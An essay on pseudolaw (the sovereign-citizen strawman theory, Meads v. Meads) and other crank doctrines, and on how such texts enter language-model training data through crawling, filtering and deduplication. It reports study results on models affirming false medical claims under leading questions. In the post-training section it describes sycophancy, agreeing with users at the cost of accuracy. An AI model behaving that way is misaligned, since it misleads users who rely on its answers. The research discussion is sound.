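# Pseudolaw and Other Crank Doctrines in AI Training Data, and Whether Language Models Repeat Them

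## What pseudolaw and other crank doctrines are

Pseudolaw is a body of false, legal-sounding rules that its adherents take to be the true or superior law. The best-known adherents are sovereign citizens, a loose group who believe that statutes, taxes and courts bind only people who have agreed to them. Similar systems in medicine and physics include a regimen of juices and enemas sold as a cancer cure, and "free energy" machines that supposedly run forever. These are all crank doctrines, which are false systems of linked claims about law, medicine or science that a subculture holds and states in its own technical vocabulary.

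Adherents of these doctrines publish a great deal on the open web. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gather much of their training text there, and many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot how to escape a debt, using words from a sovereign-citizen video, may be asking a model trained both on pages that make the video's claims and on court judgments that reject them. Experiments can test which of these shapes the answer, but most of the relevant ones concern medicine and very few concern pseudolaw, so claims about how models treat pseudolaw often rest on inference from medical results.

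### Doctrine, error and dissent

A doctrine differs from a single false claim because its claims support one another. Someone who thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon can drop that belief without revising any others. A sovereign citizen who loses in court can explain the loss by saying that the court was dealing with the wrong legal person or never had authority, and then treat the defeat as more evidence of corruption.

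*The Internationalisation of Pseudolaw* (Hobbs, Young and McIntyre, 2024) defines pseudolaw by three elements. Adherents copy the form of legal argument, including citations to statutes and cases. They base their arguments on a different story about where law comes from, usually one in which a good original law survives beneath a corrupt modern one. They also appear to sincerely believe the result. A tenant without a lawyer who misreads a statute is making an honest error, because the tenant argues sincerely in legal form but has no rival story about the law. A litigant who thinks Freemasons have taken over the judiciary has a story and believes it, but does not present it as legal argument, so this is not pseudolaw either.

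Novel legal arguments are harder to separate from pseudolaw. Lawyers often stretch precedents, and sometimes they win. Hobbs and colleagues concede that a clear line may be impossible to draw, since novel and pseudolegal arguments share sources and phrasing. The two differ in their underlying norms. *Pseudolaw and sovereign citizens* (Hobbs, 2026), a research paper for the parliament of New South Wales, describes an Australian litigant who noticed that the constitution states the Governor-General's salary in pounds. He concluded that every law passed since the country adopted decimal currency is invalid. The clause is real, but no accepted principle of constitutional law leads from it to his conclusion.

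Pseudolaw can be called false because its adherents use it to make predictions that fail, such as that a fine will lapse or that a bank will have to cancel a mortgage. According to Hobbs, no court in any country has ever accepted a pseudolegal argument. The legal scholar Susan Koniak argued in the 1990s that such a system is itself a form of law, with its own texts and its own way of reading them, but a doctrine can be law in that sense and still lead to false predictions.

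In science, a crank doctrine can be hard to tell from a minority view. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea for decades. But he argued from fossils and rock formations that his opponents also accepted as evidence, and studies of the sea floor eventually confirmed that continents move. The number of people who hold a view is therefore a poor test of whether it is a crank doctrine. A better test is whether its holders share terms and methods with their critics and allow bad results to count against them. The distinction is less clear than in law, because no court rules on it and many respectable scientists have defended a favourite theory for too long.

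### The strawman theory

The strawman theory is the pseudolegal claim that the state created a separate legal person, often marked by a name in capitals, which bears a human being's debts and duties. Put together from Hobbs's account, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Every human being is born sovereign, with natural rights that no legislature granted. An older and truer law, the "Common Law" or "God's Law", protects those rights.
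2. At some point malevolent interests took over the state. Adherents disagree about when. Australian litigants have named the Treaty of Versailles, a 1973 change to the Queen's title, and the Australia Acts of 1986.
3. The usurped state has no power over a natural person, so it makes an artificial one. It does this by issuing a birth certificate, and the name in capitals on the certificate belongs to the artificial person, the strawman.
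4. Statutes, taxes, fines and judgments apply to the strawman only.
5. The human being becomes liable by accepting hidden contracts on the strawman's behalf. Driving licences and vehicle registrations are such contracts, and so is almost any dealing with an official.
6. A person who cuts the tie to the strawman and refuses the contracts therefore owes nothing.

If someone accepts the first five steps, the sixth more or less follows, which must be part of the theory's appeal. The theory also starts from a real legal distinction between natural persons and legal ones. A company, for example, can owe money that its shareholders do not owe. Adherents apply this distinction between two parties to a single human being, whom they divide into a natural person and a separate legal one.

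Much of pseudolaw's reasoning is built into its vocabulary. Netolitzky's *After the Hammer* describes an Alberta man, Adam Gauthier, who drove without a licence, insurance or registration, with a plate that read "private non commercial use only". Adherents call this "travelling" rather than driving, and anyone who accepts the term has already accepted that the licensing rules cover some other activity. The term "living man" similarly implies that the person named on the summons is something else.

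The theory came out of the American far right. Posse Comitatus, a white supremacist Christian movement of the late 1960s, recognised no legitimate government above the county, and in the 1970s and 1980s it won support among Midwestern farmers facing foreclosure. As it fell apart, self-appointed "common-law courts" and armed militias took up its ideas, while tax protesters supplied arguments against the federal income tax. Sovereign citizens grew out of these groups and ideas in the early 1990s. Hobbs reports their arguments in at least 32 countries, but the list behind that number includes Ireland twice and counts England, Scotland and Wales separately. Correcting for this leaves 29 states outside the United States. Many current adherents may know nothing about this history. Sellers adapt the theory to their audience, presenting it as income-tax tricks on TikTok or as wellness talk on Instagram.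 The COVID-19 pandemic brought in more people. A 2024 South Australian study, the only one of its kind in Australia, found that pseudolaw cases rose during the pandemic and stayed above their earlier level, though it counted only cases with reported judgments from higher courts.

### *Meads v. Meads*

Adherents act on the theory by filing documents, and the standard guide to those documents is a judgment in a Canadian divorce case. In June 2012 Crystal Meads asked the Alberta Court of Queen's Bench to assign a single judge to the case. Her husband, Dennis Meads, responded with documents that named the judge as his fiduciary (someone legally bound to act in his interest) and set fines for anyone who dealt with him or used his name. One document was a contract between DENNIS LARRY MEADS and ::Dennis-Larry: Meads::. Under it, the man could make his support payments from a $100 billion treasury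 account that the capitalised person supposedly held.

Associate Chief Justice John Rooke granted the wife's request in *Meads v. Meads* (Rooke, 2012). That ruling alone would have taken a page or two, but he wrote 736 paragraphs because other people kept bringing the court the same documents. He named the phenomenon "Organized Pseudolegal Commercial Arguments", or OPCA. "Commercial" refers to the sale of the scripts through seminars, books and DVDs by promoters, whom Rooke calls gurus.

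ABlawg's *The Organized Pseudolegal Commercial Argument (OPCA) Litigant Case*, a summary on the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, lists most of Rooke's many telltale signs. Litigants add colons and dashes to their names, or append "of the Meads family". They put thumbprints and postage stamps on their papers, sign in odd colours, and pay notaries for stamps that no rule requires. They cite the American Uniform Commercial Code in Canadian courts. Some write "accepted for value" across a bill at a 45-degree angle. This practice, known as A4V, extends the strawman theory. Its sellers claim that the government keeps a secret account of millions of dollars in each person's name, and that the right notation turns a bill into a cheque on that account.

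Ordinary law is enough to reject all these arguments. Legislatures can impose duties on people who never agreed to them, and a superior court's authority does not depend on a litigant's consent. Spelling a person's name differently does not create a second legal person. A contract needs agreement on both sides, and Rooke points out that nobody can impose one on a stranger by declaring that silence means agreement. The exceptions are narrow, such as when someone uses a service that was offered. Parties may fix damages in advance, but only at a reasonable amount, and Meads wanted $100 million for each use of his name, in which he also claimed copyright. Rooke said the copyright would presumably belong to the parents if a personal name were a creative work, which he doubted.

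The doctrine is inconsistent about contracts. Adherents insist that no obligation binds a person without agreement, but they also send notices meant to bind a judge or a bank if the recipient doesn't reply.

Netolitzky reviewed the judgment six years later. He is a lawyer on the staff of the same court, so he is hardly neutral, but he lists its faults freely. Rooke had a little over three months to work on it. He found 149 Canadian judgments about such arguments, and later searches found another 384 from the same period. He missed litigation that went back to the 1950s and nearly everything from Quebec. He described the Freemen-on-the-Land, a Canadian branch, as having right-wing overtones, but later research found them mostly left-leaning. The judgment is therefore a poor record of how many cases there were and who brought them. Its catalogue of signs held up much better, and Netolitzky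 could name only one notable addition. Because the vocabulary changes so little, a court clerk can easily recognise it, and perhaps software can too.

It is less certain whether the signs identify a distinct kind of person. Rooke thought that other people without lawyers almost never show them. ABlawg raises the possibility that some of these litigants are simply desperate people who searched the internet for help and seized on what they found. Consistent with that, Dennis Meads himself dropped the arguments after the judgment and hired a lawyer for a time. But James Knutson had used one pseudolegal strategy after another since 2016 to avoid paying credit card and mortgage debts, according to a 2018 Alberta decision quoted in barnoldlaw's *Knutson, Mayan Calendar and Postal Court* (2024). In 2022 Rooke was still dealing with such litigants, including Sandra Anderson, whom the court had already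 declared a vexatious litigant, as barnoldlaw's *OPCA notarisation and magic beans* (2022) records.

### A medical and a scientific doctrine

Gerson therapy is named after Max Gerson, a German-born physician who practised in New York from the 1930s. Gerson held that cancer is a disease of the whole body, which sets in when toxins build up, the liver fails to clear them, and sodium displaces potassium in the cells. Patients follow a salt-free vegetarian diet, drink a glass of fresh juice almost every waking hour, take potassium, and give themselves several coffee enemas a day. The key idea is "detoxification", which holds that toxins cause the tumour, so removing them with enemas treats it. Proponents call fever, nausea or pain during treatment a "healing reaction" and take it as a sign that the toxins are leaving, so they count feeling worse as evidence that the therapy is working.

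The liver breaks down harmful substances, and cells depend on a balance of sodium and potassium. But no controlled trial has shown that the Gerson regime works against cancer, and the US National Cancer Institute found no evidence of benefit when it reviewed Gerson's own cases in the 1940s and 1950s. The enemas can upset the body's salts badly enough to kill. Patients who choose the regime over surgery or chemotherapy also lose time.

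Free-energy inventors claim that their machines put out more energy than they take in, which they call "overunity". Many attribute the surplus to "zero-point energy". In physics, that term means the energy a quantum system still has in its lowest possible state. The inventors reason that empty space is full of this energy and that their machines break no law of physics because they draw on it. But a system in its lowest state has no lower state to drop to, so no machine can run continuously by extracting that energy.

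Free-energy promoters misuse "coefficient of performance" in much the same way. Engineers rate a heat pump by dividing the heat it delivers by the electricity it consumes. A figure of 3 is normal because the pump moves heat that was already outdoors. Promoters treat any figure above 1 as proof that a machine created the extra energy.

The legal doctrine differs from these two in how people find out that it is false. The result of a clinical trial or a careful measurement applies in every country. Judges reject the strawman theory country by country, in long rulings that few people outside the law read, and they have to quote the theory to reject it.

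### How closely the filings resemble lawyers' work

A register is the style of language typical of a setting, such as a court filing or a hospital note. *I hereby and herein claim liberties* (Griffin, 2023) examines how well sovereign citizens reproduce the legal register. It compares two sets of documents from the chancery court of Cook County, Illinois, one written by attorneys and the other by sovereign citizens. Griffin, a linguist with a law degree, counted features that scholars associate with legal English, compared the attorneys' rates with those in 746 million words of general written American English, and tested the differences between the two sets for statistical significance.

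| | Attorneys | Sovereign citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 138 | 250 |
| Words | 302,857 | 359,428 |
| Parties | 38 | 52 |
| "I" per 100,000 words | 60 | 279 |
| "You" per 100,000 words | 24 | 114 |
| All subject and object pronouns per 100,000 words | 1,015 | 1,581 |
| "NO" in capitals, total | 2 | 109 |
| Filings mainly in double spacing | 72.5% | 28.8% |

Sovereign citizens use negation and the passive voice at rates not significantly different from the attorneys'. They use fewer nominalisations (nouns made out of verbs, such as "enforcement") and far more pronouns, with the widest gap in first-person pronouns. The attorneys' filings contain "I" only in sworn statements and reported speech. Sovereign citizens use it to declare their status and power, as in "I am NOT as I AM NOT a Corporation".

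Griffin reads this as a kind of magic, in which the writers see lawyers achieve large effects with set phrases, then copy and exaggerate those phrases. Griffin also finds signs that the writers are just bad at legal writing. They write "the below signed" where attorneys write "the undersigned", and their line spacing and alignment tend to follow Microsoft Word's defaults. Both explanations are probably right, for different features.

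The significance tests need some caution because they treat each word as an independent observation, when all the words came from a few dozen parties and one prolific writer can shift a total. Such tests find differences too easily, so the two matches are, if anything, stronger evidence of similarity than they look. A bigger limitation is that Griffin had no filings from ordinary people without lawyers, who may also use "I" often. All the documents also came from one urban courthouse, through one law clerk. The study does support the limited conclusion that pseudolaw resembles real legal writing in some of its basic grammar but can be recognized by its pronouns, stock phrases and layout.

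### How a language model comes to its answer

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. It goes through a training corpus, a body of text mostly from the web, and predicts each piece of text (a word or part of a word) from the pieces before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the pieces that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns to estimate P(next piece | preceding text), which does not measure whether the text is true. It can learn how a pseudolaw template is worded from a guru's own copy or from a judgment that reprints one, as Rooke did with two of Meads's documents in his appendices.

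Documents about a doctrine take different sides, and we can count how many take each. A claim's support ratio is the share of documents that endorse it, counting only those that take a side. Suppose 30 pages recommend writing "accepted for value" on bills, 10 warn against it, and 60 mention the practice without judging it. The support ratio is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent.

In post-training, developers turn the predictor into an assistant with preferred ways of answering by training it further on example conversations and on ratings of its replies. They can use this stage to teach pushback, the part of an answer that tells the user a premise is false. But people often give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, so a model trained on such ratings may learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Pushback and sycophancy conflict most over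 a presuppositional prompt, a question that takes a claim for granted, such as "How does Gerson therapy shrink tumours?" or "Which form separates me from my strawman?" Supplying the requested details would sound helpful, but a correct reply has to reject the question's premise.

Many assistants also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a question is asked, for example by web search, and give them to the model along with the user's words. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers, but the answer now depends on what the search returned. If the search term is a data void, meaning that few reliable pages exist for it, unreliable pages fill the results. Crank doctrines readily create data voids because gurus coin new terms. The one notable addition that Netolitzky made to Rooke's catalogue came from followers of an American guru, Carl Lentz, who sign their court papers "i: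 a man" and call themselves "idiots to legalese". For some time, anyone who searched for those phrases presumably found mainly the people who used them.

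## How crank texts enter training data and how many there are

Crank pages get into training data the same way most other web pages do. A program downloads them, and no later step removes them. People can also plant false medical text in a corpus on purpose, but crank text gets in without that. Suppose a sovereign-citizen website publishes a 1,500-word article about paying off a credit card by writing "accepted for value" across the bill. The article has correct spelling and clear headings, and it cites the Uniform Commercial Code.

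Most AI companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on one of its model families, reports how many web documents were left after each processing step.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Downloading pages and extracting their text | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
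| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Sampling by topic and quality score | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty survived these steps, none of which tests whether a page is true. Many of the documents removed were copies or were not in English, so an original article in English has a much better chance of surviving.

### Where the pages come from

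The web documents came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that most developers use. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. The blog host blogspot.com was among its most frequent domains in December 2025. Common Crawl does not collect pages that require a login, so it misses a lot of social media. It can include a guru's free blog but mostly leaves out their videos and private groups.

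Crank texts enter training data by different routes in different fields. Pseudolaw comes mainly from adherents' own sites, which offer templates, seminar notes and copies of affidavits. Court filings are harder to find online because many are held in court registries or behind paywalls, and Griffin needed a law clerk's help to get the Cook County documents. Filings reach the open web when an adherent posts a copy or a judge quotes one. Medical doctrines spread through personal blogs and shops that sell supplements and devices.

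Crank physics circulates on forums and preprint servers, which publish papers before any review. One such server, viXra, accepts almost any paper. The Olmo developers ran a separate crawl for PDFs, starting from academic sites and paper repositories. It found 238 million documents, of which about 108 million passed the filters. A free-energy paper laid out like a journal article could enter the training data through this crawl.

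Court judgments and warnings that reject a doctrine have to quote it, so a search for the doctrine's vocabulary returns texts by critics as well as believers.

### Crawling

Common Crawl cannot fetch every page, so it chooses mainly by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher for a site that many others can reach through a few links. In *A Golden Age*, Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2023) measured this score for conspiracy sites. They began with one or two known sites for each of five theories (QAnon, COVID-19, UFOs, 9/11 and the flat Earth), followed links to similar sites, and checked the candidates by hand.

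Of the 755 sites on their final list, 446 appeared in Common Crawl's link data for early 2021, so a fringe subject does not keep a site out of the crawl. In all five groups, average centrality was above the average for the web. However, the researchers found these sites by following links, which favours well-linked ones, and none of the five theories is pseudolegal.

Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, studied 5.65 million sites and found almost no relation between the share of a site's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched and the share of those fetched pages that a quality filter kept (a correlation of −0.08). Ostendorff, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, proposes fetching three pages from each site, scoring them, and fetching more from sites whose pages score well. In simulations, this produced up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages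 per download as crawling all sites equally. But the study defines quality as a classifier's prediction that a page will be useful for training. If the "accepted for value" article scores well, so will other pages on its site, and this method would fetch more of them.

Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay out by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, though the big AI companies' crawlers generally comply. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on news sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable with those on sites it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with such a file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 per cent in September 2023.

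Crawler blocking appears to be changing the corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined FineWeb, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. The share of FineWeb text that a classifier rated as educational rose slightly over a similar period, so that kind of score does not reveal a falling supply of reliable news. Blocking may explain only part of the fall. Some publishers that block most crawlers have licensed their articles to one company, whose models may be trained on text that the public corpora lack.

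Both studies deal with news, and law could be different. American court opinions are available in bulk, but CanLII, the free database where most people would look up *Meads v. Meads*, forbids bulk downloading. Pseudolaw gurus want readers, so they have little reason to restrict access to their pages. If other legal databases follow CanLII, rulings against pseudolaw will be harder to collect than pages that promote it, though I expect this to vary a great deal by country.

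### Cleaning and scoring

Next, software strips out the page's code and keeps the text. This removes much of what makes pseudolaw look odd, including coloured ink, thumbprints, postage stamps and notes written at a 45-degree angle. It also removes the line spacing and alignment that set Griffin's sovereign citizens apart from attorneys. The wording that remains is the part of pseudolaw that most resembles real law.

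The Olmo developers then used simple rules to drop pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols, too much internal repetition or common spam phrases, and pages in other languages. The imagined article passes all of these rules, but a blank affidavit full of colons and underscores might not. Some developers also measure capital letters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model that Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), includes the fraction of words in capitals among its quality signals. That could lower the score of a page that prints names in capitals, as strawman theorists do, but it would also affect old statutes and contracts, and would not affect an article that explains the theory in ordinary sentences.

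After removing duplicates, the Olmo developers scored each page with a small classifier trained to distinguish good examples from a sample of ordinary web text. The good examples came from collections of chatbot conversations and from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A high score therefore means that a page reads like a helpful explanation, as a pseudolaw guide titled "How to discharge a debt in five steps" would.

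*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested whether a quality filter's scores follow accuracy. It rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly, and with that many articles, even a modest difference should have been visible.

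The same study found that, in opinion pieces from American school newspapers, first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by about 5 percentage points and doubling an article's length raised it by about 9. Sovereign citizens' frequent use of "I" might lower their filings' scores slightly, but the length of the filings could offset this. The GPT-3 filter is old, and newer classifiers learn from different examples, but they still learn from style and subject. Nothing in the Olmo recipe would teach a classifier to recognise a false legal rule.

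### Duplicates and mixing

Removing duplicates reduces the number of crank texts in training data, because adherents copy so much. If 500 sites post the same affidavit, the first pass keeps one of the identical copies. The second pass finds near-copies, such as pages that differ only in their headers, and keeps the most recently crawled. Substantially reworded versions remain as separate documents. Removing duplicates also leaves fewer news stories that debunk a doctrine, since many papers print the same agency report.

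The third pass looks for passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words) that occur more than once in a batch of documents, and deletes repeats while keeping at least one copy. A judgment that reprints a guru's template shares such a passage with the guru's website, so the software could delete the template from the judgment and keep it on the website, or the reverse.

Some developers worry that deduplication deletes too much. *CuraWeb* (2026) points out that specialist documents share a dense technical vocabulary, so software that compares meanings tends to mistake them for duplicates. It proposes deleting a document only after a weighted vote over several comparisons. Crank texts also share a dense vocabulary, so a method that spares real technical writing for that reason would probably spare them too.

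Finally, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. For Olmo 3, they sorted web pages into 24 topics, ranked the pages within each topic by quality score, then dropped the worst and repeated the best. In the report's example, the bottom 40 per cent is removed and the top 5 per cent is used seven times. They chose the balance of topics by training many tiny models on different mixes and comparing their results on standard tests. As a result, they used much more text about science, mathematics and software. A well-written free-energy page would probably count as science, so both adjustments could increase its share of the training data. Developers are unlikely to notice the problem from the tests, because a few thousand such pages would hardly change a model's average score in mathematics or coding.

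### Counting false medical claims

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, counted how often text in three public corpora endorses particular medical claims and then tested models on the same claims. The corpora were Dolma (2.3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.2 trillion) and C4 (0.15 trillion).

The researchers started with a less contentious subject, the abbreviations doctors use in hospital notes. They asked models to expand them and estimated how many documents in each corpus used them in the medical sense. On one set of 147 abbreviations and meanings, models were more accurate on pairs that appeared more often in a corpus, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in a collection of hospital notes but in only about 12 Dolma documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model tested that expanded it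 correctly. Larger models were more accurate on rare terms. Pseudolaw has its own shorthand too, so how well a model understands "accepted for value" probably also depends on how many pages use it, though this is an inference from medicine.

For the disputed claims they chose 12 pairs of terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism". They searched for documents that contained both terms, and then picked out those where the terms came within 200 characters of each other, because many pages mention both without connecting them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted up to 100 of these close matches per claim into support, against and unknown. The support ratio leaves out the unknowns:

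support ratio = support ÷ (support + against)

To estimate the number of supporting documents in the whole corpus, they scaled the sample up:

supporting documents = documents with both terms × share with the terms close together × support ÷ (support + against + unknown)

In an invented example, 200,000 documents contain both terms, and 10 per cent of them, or 20,000, use the terms close together. In a sample of 100 of those, 30 documents support the claim, 50 oppose it and 20 are unclear. The estimate is 20,000 × 30 ÷ 100, or 6,000 supporting documents. The support ratio is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true ratio could easily be anywhere from 28 to 48 per cent.

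The table gives the support ratio for each real pair, with the estimated number of supporting documents in brackets. MMS, or "Miracle Mineral Solution", is a bleach sold as a cure. C4 predates the pandemic, so it has no figures for COVID-19.

| Pair of terms | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 66% (330) | 95% (45) | 54% (83) |
| Fluoride, cancer | 61% (5,000) | 75% (130) | 56% (3,300) |
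| Gerson therapy, cancer | 52% (7,200) | 50% (150) | 57% (1,800) |
| Antiperspirant, breast cancer | 43% (1,800) | 54% (30) | 47% (470) |
| Vaccines, autism | 31% (46,000) | 44% (700) | 25% (19,000) |
| Ivermectin, COVID | 30% (27,000) | – | 35% (7,700) |
| Mask, oxygenation | 29% (390) | 0% (0) | 33% (52) |
| Chelation therapy, autism | 23% (990) | 44% (45) | 24% (550) |
| Chelation therapy, cancer | 20% (780) | 19% (24) | 0% (0) |
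| 5G, COVID | 13% (7,000) | – | 4% (1,100) |
| MMS, autism | 6% (120) | 58% (8) | 5% (66) |
| Vaccines, microchips | 4% (330) | 4% (1) | 10% (390) |

About half of the documents that take a side on Gerson therapy support it in all three corpora, which is an unusually high share. The claim that vaccines cause autism has over six times as many supporting documents in Dolma as Gerson therapy does, but they make up a much smaller share, presumably because so many doctors and journalists have written against the claim. Few people refute magnet therapy. If that explanation is right, the claims with the highest shares of support will often be obscure ones that never caused a public scandal.

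Jia and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the Dolma documents by type of source. Supporting documents came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research or medical encyclopedias. For the hospital abbreviations, research papers were the most common source.

### Whether the ratio predicts what models say

The researchers put each claim to four general models of similar size: Alpaca, Flan T5, OLMo Instruct and LLaMA 3.1 Instruct. They asked once directly ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and once with a question that assumed the claim was true ("How does X cause Y?"). One of the researchers classified the answers by hand.

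| | Denied the claim | Supported it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 85% | 10% | 4% |
| Presuppositional prompt | 54% | 31% | 13% |

Twelve claims and four models make 48 answers per row, so the rise in support from 10 to 31 per cent amounts to about ten answers. The errors also varied in type. When the question was how chelation therapy (a treatment for metal poisoning) treats cancer, Flan T5's answer was that doctors use it for cancer. The answers from Alpaca and LLaMA 3.1 suggested it might work, then mentioned the lack of evidence. Models with extra medical training did no better on direct questions, where their answers supported 17 per cent of the claims, and only slightly better on questions that assumed the claim was true, where the figure was 27 per cent.

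To compare the models' answers with the corpora, the researchers gave each denial 0 points, each neutral answer 1 and each supporting answer 2, then added up the points for each claim. The score correlated positively with the support ratio (0.28) and slightly negatively with the number of supporting documents (−0.20). Magnet therapy and fluoride had the highest support ratios, and none of the three models with public training data denied either claim. Yet Dolma has only about 330 documents in favour of magnet therapy.

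This makes sense for a program that learns which text is likely to come next. Once a model has been trained on enough text about a topic, its output depends mostly on how that text usually continues after the topic comes up. A denial usually follows a claim with 46,000 supporters and 100,000 opponents, but usually doesn't follow one with 330 supporters and 170 opponents.

The statistics are much weaker than the explanation. With only 12 claims, a correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to pass the usual test of significance, and the researchers say that neither figure is strong. They also split the claims into a low-ratio half and a high-ratio half. OLMo's average score rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but with six claims in each half, that is a total difference of two points, the value of a single supporting answer. Alpaca's rise from 0.5 to 1.5 is more convincing.

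The result may also not hold for today's leading models. The four models tested are old and had between 7 and 11 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Today's leading models are far larger and have had much more post-training, which can teach a model to reject a claim whatever the ratio in its corpus. GPT-4o may also have misclassified some documents. It agreed with human readers 98 per cent of the time on the abbreviations, but deciding whether a rambling blog post endorses a cure is harder. Finally, a correlation cannot show that the documents caused the answers, so the support ratio is best used as a plausible guide to which claims deserve testing.

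### How to count pseudolaw

The same method would work for pseudolaw. A researcher would choose pairs of terms such as "strawman" and "birth certificate", or "accepted for value" and "debt", search a public corpus for documents that use them close together, and sort a sample by the side each document takes. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a possible tool for this, a system that searches whole training datasets rather than the samples earlier audits relied on.

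The result would depend heavily on the choice of terms. "Sovereign citizen" is mostly an outsider's label, so a search for it would return news reports and judgments and produce a low support ratio. A search for "living man" would return more texts by believers. A fair count would need several pairs, some from each side, and would report them separately.

Some of Rooke's telltale signs would be useless as search terms in the tool that Jia and colleagues used, because it ignores capitalization and its index could not handle special characters. The tool could not distinguish DENNIS LARRY MEADS from Dennis Larry Meads, or find the colons in ::Dennis-Larry: Meads::.

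Quotation is a bigger problem in law than in medicine. In a judgment, the few hundred characters around "accepted for value" might come from a reprinted affidavit and look like an endorsement. The classifier would need to read the start of the document, or preferably all of it, and someone with legal training should check many of its decisions. It would also be worth counting words, because a count of documents treats *Meads v. Meads* the same as a three-paragraph blog post.

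The ratio is hard to guess. Canadian courts alone had issued hundreds of judgments on these arguments before *Meads*, and newspapers often report on sovereign citizens who lose in court. But a judge usually writes about the arguments in one case, while a guru can write a new page for every kind of bill. The ratio may well be low for famous ideas such as the strawman and much higher for newer or more technical ones, as it is for magnet therapy.

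*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens, could provide another way to estimate the number of crank texts. Its documents are labeled for technical correctness, from "Technically Flawed" to "Exceptionally Correct", so researchers could count the documents that contain pseudolegal terms and have the lowest label. They would first have to check that the labels separate bad law from good law, because legal errors are harder to spot than errors in a calculation.

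### Newer audits

Audits of newer corpora tend not to count crank texts. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) examined 3 million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and classed 4.1 per cent of the Common Crawl pages and 3.9 per cent of the FineWeb pages as toxic. Over half of the toxic content in Common Crawl was sexual. These totals don't show how many pages promote a false cure, and a polite article about coffee enemas would not look toxic in the usual sense.

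Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, comes closer, because it measures whether corrections reach a corpus along with the errors. peS2o, the scientific part of Dolma, contains about 12,200 papers that journals have retracted. In a sample of these, 79 per cent had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus. In a collection of European Union laws, 1,989 of the 2,082 passages that the EU had officially corrected were still in their original, wrong form.

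Most of these errors are unrelated to crank doctrines. Journals retract papers for plagiarism and honest mistakes as well as for fraud, and the legal errors are slips such as "one year" for "two years". But they show how a corpus can contain a claim without its refutation when the two are in different documents, as a pseudolaw template and the judgment that rejects it are.

Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about the corrected laws. Of the 127 answers that chose one version, 57 chose the wrong one, which is close to what guessing would produce. In another test, a model trained on legal text was no more likely to prefer the errors than the general model it was built from, so the study does not show that the errors came from these datasets. One AI model, Claude, did almost all of the reading and judging, and a law student checked only some examples. Gracia's company sells related tools.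 The counts of uncorrected laws are fairly easy to verify and deserve more confidence than the tests of models.

### AI-written text returning to the web

People can ask a chatbot to write a pseudolegal letter or an article on detoxification and then post the result online, where a crawler may collect it to train the next model. Gracia lists such a loop as a plausible consequence of uncorrected errors but did not measure it. The way developers build corpora gives some reasons to expect it.

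The Olmo quality classifier was trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text, so it should give a higher score to a crank article that a chatbot has written or tidied up than to a clumsy original. A chatbot would also correct slips like "the below signed".

Copying one affidavit 500 times adds little to a corpus, because software removes the copies. But if 500 people each ask a chatbot for their own version, the results may differ enough to count as 500 documents. That would raise the number of supporting documents, and also the support ratio unless critics wrote more as well. Critics can use chatbots too, and many chatbots will add a warning to such an affidavit or refuse to write it.

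Text can also return to training data through users' chats. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that if a company trains on its users' conversations, pages that users bring into a chat can end up in the training data even when the original site blocks the company's training crawler. An affidavit that someone pastes into a chat for the model to improve could end up there in the same way.

Researchers could look for the loop by repeating Jia and colleagues' count on Common Crawl snapshots from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A rise in reworded pseudolaw would fit the idea, but it could also come from the growth in adherents during the pandemic. Researchers would need to identify which pages a chatbot had written, and detection software makes many mistakes, especially once a person has edited the text.

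## How a model learns to continue a doctrine in its own vocabulary

A language model predicts the next word more accurately when it takes account of the kind of document it is continuing. After "the living", the next word is probably "room" in a property listing, "wage" in an economics article and "man" in a sovereign citizen's affidavit.

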